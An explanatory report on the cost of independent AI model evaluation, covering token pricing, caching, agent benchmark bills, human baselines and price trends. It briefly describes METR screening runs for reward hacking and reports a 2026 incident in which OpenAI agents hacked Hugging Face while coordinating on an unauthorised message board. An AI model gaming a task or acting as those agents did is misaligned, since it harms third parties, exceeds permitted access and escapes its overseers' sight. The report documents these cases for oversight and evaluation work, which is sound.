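# How the cost of testing limits which AI models independent testers evaluate

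## What makes up the cost of testing a model?

An independent tester is an organisation that evaluates AI models it did not build and publishes the results under its own name. One is the nonprofit METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a running public record of how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The research institute Epoch AI and university groups also run their own tests. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

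Developers test their own models too, and the largest publish safety frameworks that name the levels of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards apply. Those levels are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three developers' frameworks on cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would lead to, OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no cybersecurity threshold. The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Developers also often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot check. A tester can put different developers' models on one scale by giving them all the same tasks, although this does not settle where a threshold should be. The scale covers only the models the tester has paid to run.

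### Tokens, steps and runs

Most outsiders reach a model through its API, the developer's paid online interface. The developer charges by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Input tokens are the text the tester sends, such as instructions and files. Output tokens are the text the model produces, and they cost more because the model generates them one at a time. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list the same basic rates for the companies' flagship models (the most capable ones on general sale), Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs one-eightieth as much, but its price rises fivefold for any request longer than 100,000 tokens.

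Many current models also work through a problem at length before they answer, producing what are called reasoning tokens. Customers usually cannot see these tokens but pay for them as output, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers. In the guide's sample request, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. At $40 per million tokens, the full output would cost 4.7 cents, against 0.6 cents for the visible answer alone. Hard problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Customers can adjust the amount of reasoning with an "effort" setting. OpenAI's help pages note that this setting does not change the price per token but can change the number of tokens, and so the total cost. A tester who wants scores at both low and high effort in practice pays for two evaluations.

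A test can be as simple as one question and one answer, but in an agent run the model attempts a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and reacting to what happens. A program called a scaffold gives the model its tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning problem about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem.

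These pieces fit into one formula:

cost per model = (tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token) + machines + graders + staff

Testers usually run each task more than once, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In an invented example, a test has 100 tasks, the tester runs each one 5 times, each run uses 2 million tokens, and tokens cost $3 per million on average. The full test uses 1 billion tokens and costs $3,000. The table changes one factor at a time, then all three.

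| Invented case | Runs per task | Tokens per run | Price per million tokens | Token bill for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2 million | $3 | $3,000 |
| More runs | 10 | 2 million | $3 | $6,000 |
| Longer runs | 5 | 8 million | $3 | $12,000 |
| Dearer model | 5 | 2 million | $15 | $15,000 |
| All three | 10 | 8 million | $15 | $120,000 |

The factors multiply, so a doubling, a quadrupling and a fivefold rise make the last bill 40 times the first. The last row's 1,000 runs (100 tasks at 10 runs each) are realistic, since METR also does about 1,000 runs per model, with six attempts at each task.

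Of the four factors, tokens per run is the hardest for a tester to predict. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on the same 500 software problems, four times each. Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from China, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than OpenAI's GPT-5. When the same model repeated the same problem, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. Kimi-K2 also used roughly 2 million more tokens on the problems that every model failed than on the ones that every model solved. The models' forecasts of their own token use were consistently too low, and the best correlation with actual use was 0.39. A price list is therefore a poor guide to which model will be expensive to test. A tester can set a token cap, the most tokens it allows in one run, but this only limits the cost and doesn't predict it.

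### Why long runs cost so much

At each new step, the scaffold sends the model the task, every earlier command and every result again. Text added at step 3 is therefore billed again at step 4, step 5 and every later step. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) calculates that if each step adds *m* tokens, a run of *T* steps has a total input of *m* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens (another invented figure). A 50-step run then sends 2.55 million input tokens and a 100-step run sends 10.1 million, although the longer run contains only 200,000 tokens of distinct text.

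Caching lowers the charge. The provider keeps the work it has already done on the earlier text and bills much less for reusing it. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text in the cache for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back. At those prices the 100-step run comes out as follows:

- Without caching, 10.1 million input tokens at $8 per million cost $80.80.
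- With caching, storing the 200,000 new tokens costs $2.00 and rereading 9.9 million old ones costs $1.98.
- If the model writes 500 tokens of output at each step, that adds $2.00 either way.

The run costs about $6 with caching and about $83 without it. Even with caching, doubling the steps from 50 to 100 more than doubles the input charge, from $1.49 to $3.98, because caching reduces but doesn't eliminate the part that grows with the square of the number of steps.

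This also means the "price per token" in the formula is an average over several prices, and the average depends on the kind of test. The cached run above averages 59 cents per million tokens on a flagship model. At the same list prices, a run would average $15 per million only if more than a fifth of its tokens were output and the rest were fresh input. Hard questions with long reasoning produce that mix, while agent runs use far more tokens, most of them cheap.

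*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites records of 8,058 real sessions with two commercial coding agents, in which 95.6% of input tokens were cache reads. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one deployment, the share was 99.3%, and the study's cost model estimated that caching cut the API bill by 88.6%. Even with cached input priced at a tenth of the normal rate, Yang and colleagues calculated that cached text made up 61% of the total cost of the 8,058 sessions.

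Deleting old material from the history to save money can instead raise the cost of a test. The cache works only as long as the start of the text stays the same, so an edit near the beginning forces the provider to process everything after it again at full price. In experiments on two models, Yang and colleagues hid all but the ten most recent command results. This cut costs by 19% and 25% without a cache discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached input was a tenth of the normal price. A smaller problem is that the stored text can expire before the model uses it again when a command takes longer than five minutes, unless the tester has paid Anthropic twice the normal input price for one-hour storage.

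### When the weights are public

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so testers don't have to pay its developer. They pay for hosting instead, either by buying tokens from a company that runs the model or by renting hardware to run it themselves.

Buying from a host is simpler, but the tester has to check which version of the model it is getting. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed the model behind an address without notice. They also found that OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, could by default serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. A score from such a host may therefore belong to a slightly different model from the one the tester meant to evaluate. METR looks for a host that gives stable, correct output and keeps no record of requests, since many of METR's tasks are private. I expect the cheapest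 host to fail one of these conditions fairly often.

A tester who rents hardware pays by the hour instead of by the token. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists an Amazon server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at $47.757 an hour, or about $8,000 for a week. Assuming one such server could run the model, the invented test's 1 billion tokens would cost $8 per million if the test took a week, or $1.15 per million if it took a day. The tester also pays for idle hours, so a small organisation that tests models occasionally pays more per token than a company that keeps its machines busy.

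Longer commitments are cheaper per hour but only help a tester who has enough work to fill a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, which is well under half of Amazon's $5.97. Caching also helps on rented hardware. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, a self-hosted open-weight model drew 86.4% of its input from the cache.

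### Building a test and adding a model

The remaining terms of the formula are machines, graders and staff. An agent that runs commands needs a computer to run them on, normally an isolated one where its mistakes do no harm. OpenAI rents such a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory for $0.48 per 20 minutes. At that rate, the 500 two-hour runs in the invented starting case would cost $1,440, nearly half as much as the tokens. Anthropic gives each customer 1,550 free hours a month on its code-running machines, which would cover all 1,000 hours of these runs. Tasks that need specialised chips cost much more.

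Scoring requires staff time even when software marks the answers. After a set of runs, METR checks for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores. Staff also have to get access to the model, see how it behaves on a small practice set, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The 1,000 or so runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks or tasks need repair.

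Building a test has a fixed cost, which does not depend on how many models are tested. It covers writing the tasks and scoring rules and making the software that runs them. METR also pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks so that it knows how long each one takes a person. Kapoor and colleagues report that connecting a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software to do it. That software was itself a large engineering project and now runs tests on hundreds of machines at once. Testers can face fixed costs again when models improve. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Measuring stronger models then means writing longer tasks and paying people for longer attempts at them.

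Once a test exists, the marginal cost of adding a model covers its tokens or hosting, its machine time, and the staff hours spent setting it up and checking its runs. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) separates the one-time cost of tuning an agent for a task from the cost of each run. Testers have to repeat much of that tuning for every new model, however few runs they make, so halving the number of runs does not halve the cost of adding a model.

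Marginal cost has the most direct effect on which models get tested. For example, a tester might have spent $500,000 on building a test and have $240,000 a year for tokens. The $500,000 is already spent, so it gives the tester no reason to prefer one model to another. The $240,000 covers 80 models at $3,000 each, but only two at $120,000 each. If the tester can afford 80 models, it can include small models, older versions and models from little-known developers. If it can afford only two, it has to weigh testing each one against every other use of the $120,000.

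Free tokens would remove that limit but not the limit on staff time. If each model takes one to two weeks, a team that tests one at a time would finish 26 to 52 a year.

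## How much have published evaluations cost?

Testers have reported costs from 12 cents to $10,926 for running one model through one set of tests. Nearly all of these figures cover only tokens and machines and leave out staff time, which can cost far more.

### Question-and-answer tests

In 2025 a small team of mostly part-time researchers wrote 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish and compared several models on them. The team spent about $290 on computing, mostly API credits, and $1,750 on hackathon prizes to get the problems written. The total of about $2,040 leaves out salaries. The team estimated that three full-time people would need three to four months to repeat the work. Even at an assumed wage of $4,000 a month each, that labour would cost at least $36,000, more than 120 times the computing bill.

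Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks the performance and price of AI models, runs question-and-answer tests on a much larger scale. DeepLearning.AI's *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives some of its costs from 2025, when it ran each model on seven benchmarks. Testing GPT-4o, which answers without lengthy reasoning, cost $109. Testing OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, cost $2,767, about 25 times as much. o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, against about 5.5 million for GPT-4o, which accounts for a factor of eight in the cost. The remaining factor of about three came from o1's higher prices.

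Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models, more than half of it on o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1,485 to test, o3-mini at high effort cost $345, and o1-mini cost $141, not much more than GPT-4o. The company spent about $2,400 on more than 80 models without lengthy reasoning, or roughly $30 each, so testing o1 cost about as much as testing 90 such models.

All of these models are now old. At the current flagship price of $40 per million output tokens, o1's 44 million tokens would cost $1,760. This is only a rough estimate of what a test would cost today, because newer models may use more or fewer tokens and testers have moved to harder questions. The cost can also depend more on the model than on the year. OpenAI charged $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro in 2025, and at that price the same 44 million tokens would have cost $26,400.

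A question-and-answer test can be expensive even without reasoning tokens if it has enough questions. Ghosh, Mai and colleagues collected the costs of many kinds of test in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 article on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of their examples is HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022 to compare 30 models on 42 sets of questions and other text tasks. For models sold through an API, testing cost from $85 for a small OpenAI model to $10,926 for J1-Jumbo, a large model from the Israeli company AI21. Open-weight models took 540 to 4,200 hours of chip time each. The whole project cost roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 per model.

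### Agent tests

The most detailed public accounts of agent testing come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues built. The team made 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run or about $4,400 per model. They tested nine models, from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to cheap ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, on nine benchmarks covering web navigation, scientific research, programming and customer service. Some models ran at more than one effort setting, and some benchmarks used two scaffolds.

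Few of the actual costs were close to those averages. In April 2026, when the live leaderboard had grown to 26,597 runs, Ghosh and colleagues took the cheapest and most expensive results from it for seven of the benchmarks. They priced a full pass, meaning one attempt at every task in a benchmark. On SciCode, which has 338 small scientific programming problems, a pass cost between 12 cents and $625. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software problems, it cost between $4 and $1,600, or between 8 cents and $32 per problem. The most expensive pass cost $2,829 and was on GAIA, whose questions require both web search and reasoning.

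The total cost of one pass on each of the seven benchmarks ranges from about $19 for the cheapest passes to $7,431 for the most expensive. The higher total is almost a fifth of the original project's bill. A tester budgeting from the $1.84 average could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, depending on the model and scaffold.

Much of this spread comes from differences in model prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Scaffolds also affect the cost. Ghosh and colleagues cite a separate $22,000 project, Exgentic, in which costs differed 33-fold across agent set-ups on identical tasks.

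Higher spending often did not produce better results. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while GPT-5 with another scaffold cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the effect of either can't be isolated. On GAIA, the most expensive run got 28.5% of the answers right, while a different agent got 57.6% for $1,686.

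The HAL team also spent money on results it had to discard. One scaffold for the customer-service benchmark had leaked test data to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this through automated log analysis, after paying a significant amount for the runs. A budget that counts only the runs with published results would omit this kind of loss.

For newer models, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, quote costs from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs every model with the same agent software. This removes the scaffold as a source of differences. The figures date from June 2026 and cover one pass by each of three models, which the paper calls Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five benchmarks:

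- SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software problems, cost $715 for Claude 5, $760 for GPT-5.5 and $935 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- SWT-bench, where the agent writes tests that expose a bug, cost $735, $460 and $810 in the same order.
- Commit0, where it builds 54 software libraries, cost $674, $300 and $64.
- GAIA, with 165 questions, cost $1,305, $122 and $297.
- SWE-bench Multimodal, with 517 software problems that include images, cost $2,270, $1,453 and $641.

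Running all five benchmarks cost $5,699 for Claude 5, $3,095 for GPT-5.5 and $2,747 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order varied by benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified and the cheapest on Commit0, where Claude 5 cost more than ten times as much. Testers therefore can't confidently predict a model's cost on one benchmark from its cost on another, even with the same scaffold.

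### Tests that need specialised chips

In PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each attempt lasts 12 hours and uses a rented graphics chip. Ghosh and colleagues estimate about $9,500 for one pass by an agent using o1, and the parts of the bill are:

- API use costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20.
- A second model, o3-mini, grades the work against 8,316 separate criteria, at $66 per paper or $1,320 in all.
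- The chips add $360, at the article's rate of $1.50 an hour.

The attempts and the grading add up to $9,680, so the published figure is slightly rounded down. The total depends heavily on which model is the judge. With o1 as the judge, grading alone would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, twice as much as the attempts. OpenAI also made a reduced version that skips running the code, because many groups could not afford the full version. Running the reduced version once costs about $4,200.

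Chips make up a much larger share of the cost of MLE-bench, another OpenAI benchmark, in which agents enter 75 past machine-learning competitions. Each attempt gets 24 hours on one chip, so trying every competition once takes 1,800 chip-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. The tokens for o1-preview, an early version of o1, brought the total to about $5,500. A cheaper model would at most have halved this total, since the chips cost the same whichever model uses them, but on HAL's benchmarks switching to a cheap model could remove nearly the whole cost.

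### Comparing the bills

The table gives the cost of testing one model once. The cost per task is the total divided by the number of tasks, where that number is known.

| Test | Date of models or prices | What the bill covers | Cost per model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, a single benchmark | April 2026 leaderboard | One pass, before caching discounts | $0.12 to $2,829 | Under 1 cent to at least $32 |
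| OpenHands Index, a single benchmark | June 2026 | One pass | $64 to $2,270 | $0.74 to $12.48 |
| Artificial Analysis, seven benchmarks | 2025 | Tokens | $109 (GPT-4o), $2,767 (o1) | – |
| HAL, nine benchmarks | September 2025 | Average over nine models | About $4,400 | $1.84 |
| MLE-bench | 2024 | One pass, tokens and chips | About $5,500 | About $73 |
| OpenHands Index, five benchmarks | June 2026 | One pass on each | $2,747 to $5,699 | $1.58 to $3.28 |
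| PaperBench | 2025 | One pass, tokens, chips and grading | About $9,500 | About $475 |
| HELM | 2022 | API models only | $85 to $10,926 | – |

The OpenHands figures are the best for comparing models, because the tasks, scaffold and period are the same for each model. Artificial Analysis's figures also allow a fair comparison, but only among models from early 2025. HAL's ranges reflect differences between scaffolds as well as between models.

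Comparisons between rows are much less reliable. GAIA cost $7.80 to $2,829 in HAL and $122 to $1,305 in the OpenHands Index, a difference that reflects the choice of models and scaffolds more than GAIA itself. The sources also calculate costs differently. The OpenHands Index records measured costs, while Kapoor and colleagues multiplied token counts by the list prices of 24 September 2025. Ghosh and colleagues estimated the PaperBench and MLE-bench totals from token bills and an assumed price for chips.

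Costs per task don't measure efficiency either, because a task can be a short programming problem or a 24-hour competition entry. At $475 per task, PaperBench isn't necessarily wasteful, but adding tasks to make its result more precise is expensive.

### What repeated runs would add

Most of these costs covered a single attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of how reliably a model succeeds. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent's score on a customer-service benchmark fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when a task counted only if the agent succeeded on all eight runs. They estimate that running everything in HAL eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000.

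The estimate of $320,000, eight times $40,000, is reasonable as a rough figure. The cost of individual runs can vary widely, but most of that variation should cancel out over more than 20,000 runs. The estimate covers running the full evaluation eight times, including the first. Repeating it eight more times after the first would bring the total to $360,000.

A tester might pay less than this estimate. HAL's costs are at list prices, and its most expensive GAIA figure is before any caching discount. Good use of caching could save a good deal on long runs. The $40,000 also includes eight more runs of the faulty scaffold, which a tester would leave out. But the estimate omits the cost of staff to check eight times as many logs. It is best read as the cost of repeating HAL's mix of models and scaffolds at 2025 prices.

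Running one agent through PaperBench eight times would cost about $76,000. A tester with $240,000 a year for computing could run 25 agents through PaperBench once, or three agents eight times. On the five OpenHands benchmarks, the same money would cover 42 models as expensive as Claude 5 once, or five of them eight times. With this budget, repeating the tests to get reliable results reduces the number of models far more than choosing PaperBench over the OpenHands benchmarks does.

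### METR's tasks and human baselines

The figures in the table exclude the cost of creating the test, which is large for METR. Its RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering tasks, each of which allows eight hours on one to six H100 chips. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that the chips for one pass through the set cost $140 to $840, before tokens. METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts to measure how well people do on the same tasks. At up to eight hours each, those attempts took up to 568 hours of skilled work, which would cost up to $56,800 at a hypothetical $100 an hour.

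METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends on a larger set of tasks called HCAST. In Daniel Filan's September 2025 podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, estimated that paying people to attempt the HCAST tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Rein gave this estimate from memory and said that a more exact number should have been at hand. It excludes the RE-Bench attempts, which were a separate project.

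Rein said that creating the tasks cost more than the human attempts and was the hardest part. METR can write a task from scratch or find suitable real work and adapt it to its own software. Real work is more realistic, but adapting it still takes staff time. Rein gave no dollar figure for either.

At the time, running the models cost much less than paying people to do the same work, even on longer tasks, where an agent might take 10 to 50 actions with a lot of reasoning before each. Rein expected that running models on very long tasks would eventually become expensive too.

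Human attempts also get more expensive as tasks get longer. Suppose METR wanted three people to attempt each of 20 tasks, again at $100 an hour. This would cost $48,000 if each task took eight hours, and $960,000 if each took a working month of 160 hours. This is a fixed cost, but it uses money and staff that could have gone into testing more models.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The largest reported computing bill here came from investigating a hack, not from testing a model. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on an unauthorised shared message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and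 collaboration* (2026).

The investigation lasted six days and reportedly used about $400,000 in API credits, ten times the cost of the whole HAL project. That is about $22,000 per person per day if all three investigators worked throughout. The amount of material partly explains the cost. Reed (2026), in *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation*, reports that the inquiry covered tens of thousands of agents and more than a thousand transcripts, too much for three people to review in six days without extensive help from AI models. At $8 per million tokens, $400,000 would buy 50 billion tokens of fresh input, compared with about 2.5 billion tokens in the logs from all of HAL's original runs.

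This figure isn't the price of testing a model. METR would not have to spend another $400,000 to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's next model. A benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so a tester can estimate the cost of adding one more model. But an investigation starts from something that has already happened, and its cost depends on how many records there are and how closely the investigators want to examine them.

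A rigorous two-month investigation would reportedly cost more than $10 million. That is at least 25 times the six-day bill for about ten times as many days, so the estimate is for more intensive work as well as a longer period. This would be a major expense even for a well-funded tester such as METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A $10 million investigation would use about a seventh of that.

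It is not clear who supplied the $400,000 in credits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The credits could have come from OpenAI, another of these companies or METR's own budget.

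## Is testing new models getting cheaper or more expensive?

Reaching a fixed score on a test gets much cheaper every year, but testing the best new model usually doesn't. Most published price studies measure the cost of a fixed level of ability, and their estimates vary widely. Two 2026 estimates of the annual decline are about 92% and about 40%.

### Two measures of falling prices

The larger figure comes from Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which estimated that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Epoch AI fixed a score on each of five benchmarks and found the cheapest way to reach it at each date, using any model, reasoning setting or token budget. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

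*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% at an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question. For a 200-question test, the cost would fall from $60 to $0.08. This drop was unusually fast. The cost fell 725-fold on unrounded figures, whereas at the average rate it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

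The cost of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach that level and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early fall is steeper because developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. Costs also fall faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than on game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

The smaller figure is a price index for the whole market, like those governments use to measure inflation. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with a capability score for each model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Zhu then used a regression to compare prices in different months at equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other ways of handling the capability scores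 gave central estimates between 29% and 59%.

All of that fall came in 2025, half of it in the two months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, although the data are consistent with anything from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Zhu also tracked the prices of individual models and found that they fell by only 7% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and instead release a better one at a similar price.

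A price per completed task would also reflect how many tokens each model uses. Zhu calculated one, but withdrew the first version's result in November because the data did not establish it. The token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. In the revised paper, two ways of calculating the trend show a rise and a third shows a fall, and all three intervals include zero. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest way to reach some score. The data therefore can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

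Epoch AI tracks the cheapest option and Zhu tracks the whole market, but this difference probably explains only part of the gap between their estimates. Zhu also found that the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell 37% a year. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell 57% a year, still far less than Epoch AI's 92%.

Another part comes from the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The total cost fell to roughly a third, so each output token must have become about three times as expensive. Epoch AI's method counts the saving from using fewer tokens, while Zhu's price per token reflects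 the newer model's improvement only partly, through the capability adjustment.

The periods differ as well. Epoch AI's estimate goes back to 2023, while Zhu's covers 18 months and ends with seven flat ones.

Neither study measures what customers pay after discounts. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. The share of use going to the most advanced ("frontier") models also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% in September, so some of the price drop probably came from businesses switching to cheaper models. Testers can't save money that way if they want to know what the best model can do.

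### What this means for a tester

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond or competition mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The paper calculated costs by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on Epoch AI's benchmark runs by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because larger models and longer reasoning offset the savings from cheaper tokens.

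| What the tester does | Change in cost over a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the same model again | Price per token falls about 7% | Zhu |
| Uses the cheapest model that reaches last year's score | Falls 5- to 13-fold | Gundlach and colleagues; Roodman |
| Tests the best new model on the same benchmark | Rises 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |

The rapid fall helps testers check whether an ability has spread to smaller models, but it doesn't help much with testing this year's flagship. If only a flagship model could do something dangerous last year, checking whether this year's small models can do it should be cheap.

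The range of 3- to 18-fold increases is wide and covers a short period, and costs may not have kept rising that fast. On SWE-bench Verified, the three leading models in the OpenHands Index cost less than $2 per problem in June 2026, well within the range that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had recorded on a subset of the same problems. The scaffolds differ, but these figures don't suggest that costs on this benchmark have risen sharply. Harder benchmarks are a more lasting source of rising costs. When the best models get nearly everything right on a test, testers can no longer use it to tell them apart and have to move to tasks that take more steps or more reasoning.

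Spending also affects the results. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved about half as fast if the cost of a run had stayed constant. A tester with a fixed budget per model would therefore have seen much less progress than one who paid for longer reasoning.

List prices are as poor a guide to the cost of testing reasoning models as they are for coding agents. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but running it on all the tasks cost 38% more. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found, in 151 runs on seven benchmarks, that reasoning tokens helped more on problems that need a sequence of steps than on recalling facts. A tester who wants a model's best score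 often has to pay for the tokens to find out whether they help.

Ben Cottier, who has studied AI prices at Epoch AI, explained why these expensive tests matter in a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025). He pointed out that reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, but that any ability they have shown soon becomes cheap. For the second point he used 2025 Epoch AI data, which showed the price of reaching a given level of performance falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. An expensive test of today's best model therefore shows early what many people will soon be able to do cheaply, and a tester who waits for the price to fall loses much of that warning.

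Cottier estimated in a talk, without a breakdown, that thorough and timely testing could cost millions of dollars a year. The estimate is plausible. Running PaperBench and the five OpenHands benchmarks eight times each would cost about $120,000 per model, based on the cost of PaperBench for o1 and of the OpenHands benchmarks for Claude 5. At that rate, $1 million would cover eight models a year, not counting staff.

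### Are agents getting more expensive per hour of work?

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the cost of AI agents compares with the wages of people doing the same work. He used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given time horizon by its length to get an hourly cost. For example, if reaching a two-hour time horizon costs $20, the hourly cost is $10.

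Ord took the costs from a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grows as the limit on spending per task rises. The curves climb steeply at first and then flatten. At the cheapest point on each curve, the hourly cost ranged from about 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Further along the curves, GPT-5's hourly cost rose from about $13 for 45-minute tasks to $120 for two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours.

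Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend would show what agents can do before anyone can afford to use them that way. But the chart covered few models, and Ord noted that its costs for OpenAI's newer models were estimates based on the prices of o1, an especially expensive model. Epoch AI objected that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release. The cost of matching their performance falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so high costs at launch may not last.

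A later reply to Ord used METR's data on individual runs to compare the estimated cost of each successful run with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks close to a model's time horizon, frontier models cost about 3% as much as people, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Limiting models to one thirty-second of the human cost (about 3%) hardly slowed progress, and the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

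The two sides disagree mostly because they count different things as the cost. Ord used the spending limit at which a model's time horizon stops growing much. That limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model can solve, but Ord divided it by the time horizon, which is shorter than those tasks. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29.

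METR's data therefore support the reply on the cost of a typical success, which is a small and roughly stable share of the human cost. The exact share is less certain because the data for most models include only a total token count for each run, not separate input and output counts, and different models used different scaffolds. Looking only at successes also selects for cheaper runs. Including failures raised the cost noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but not for most other models.

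A tester also has to pay for failed runs and the longest runs, so Ord's spending limits may be a better guide to how much it should budget than the $1.29 median. METR's actual bills can be even higher. METR told Ord that it keeps running models until their performance levels off, because it wants to measure the best they can do regardless of cost. Sometimes it spends many times more than a model needed to reach its final score.

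### Cheap for an employer, expensive for a tester

Costs can rise because models are doing larger tasks, or because they use more computing relative to the cost of having a person do the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for keeping these explanations apart. The steady 3% figure is evidence against a large increase in computing relative to human cost, but larger tasks alone can use up a tester's budget.

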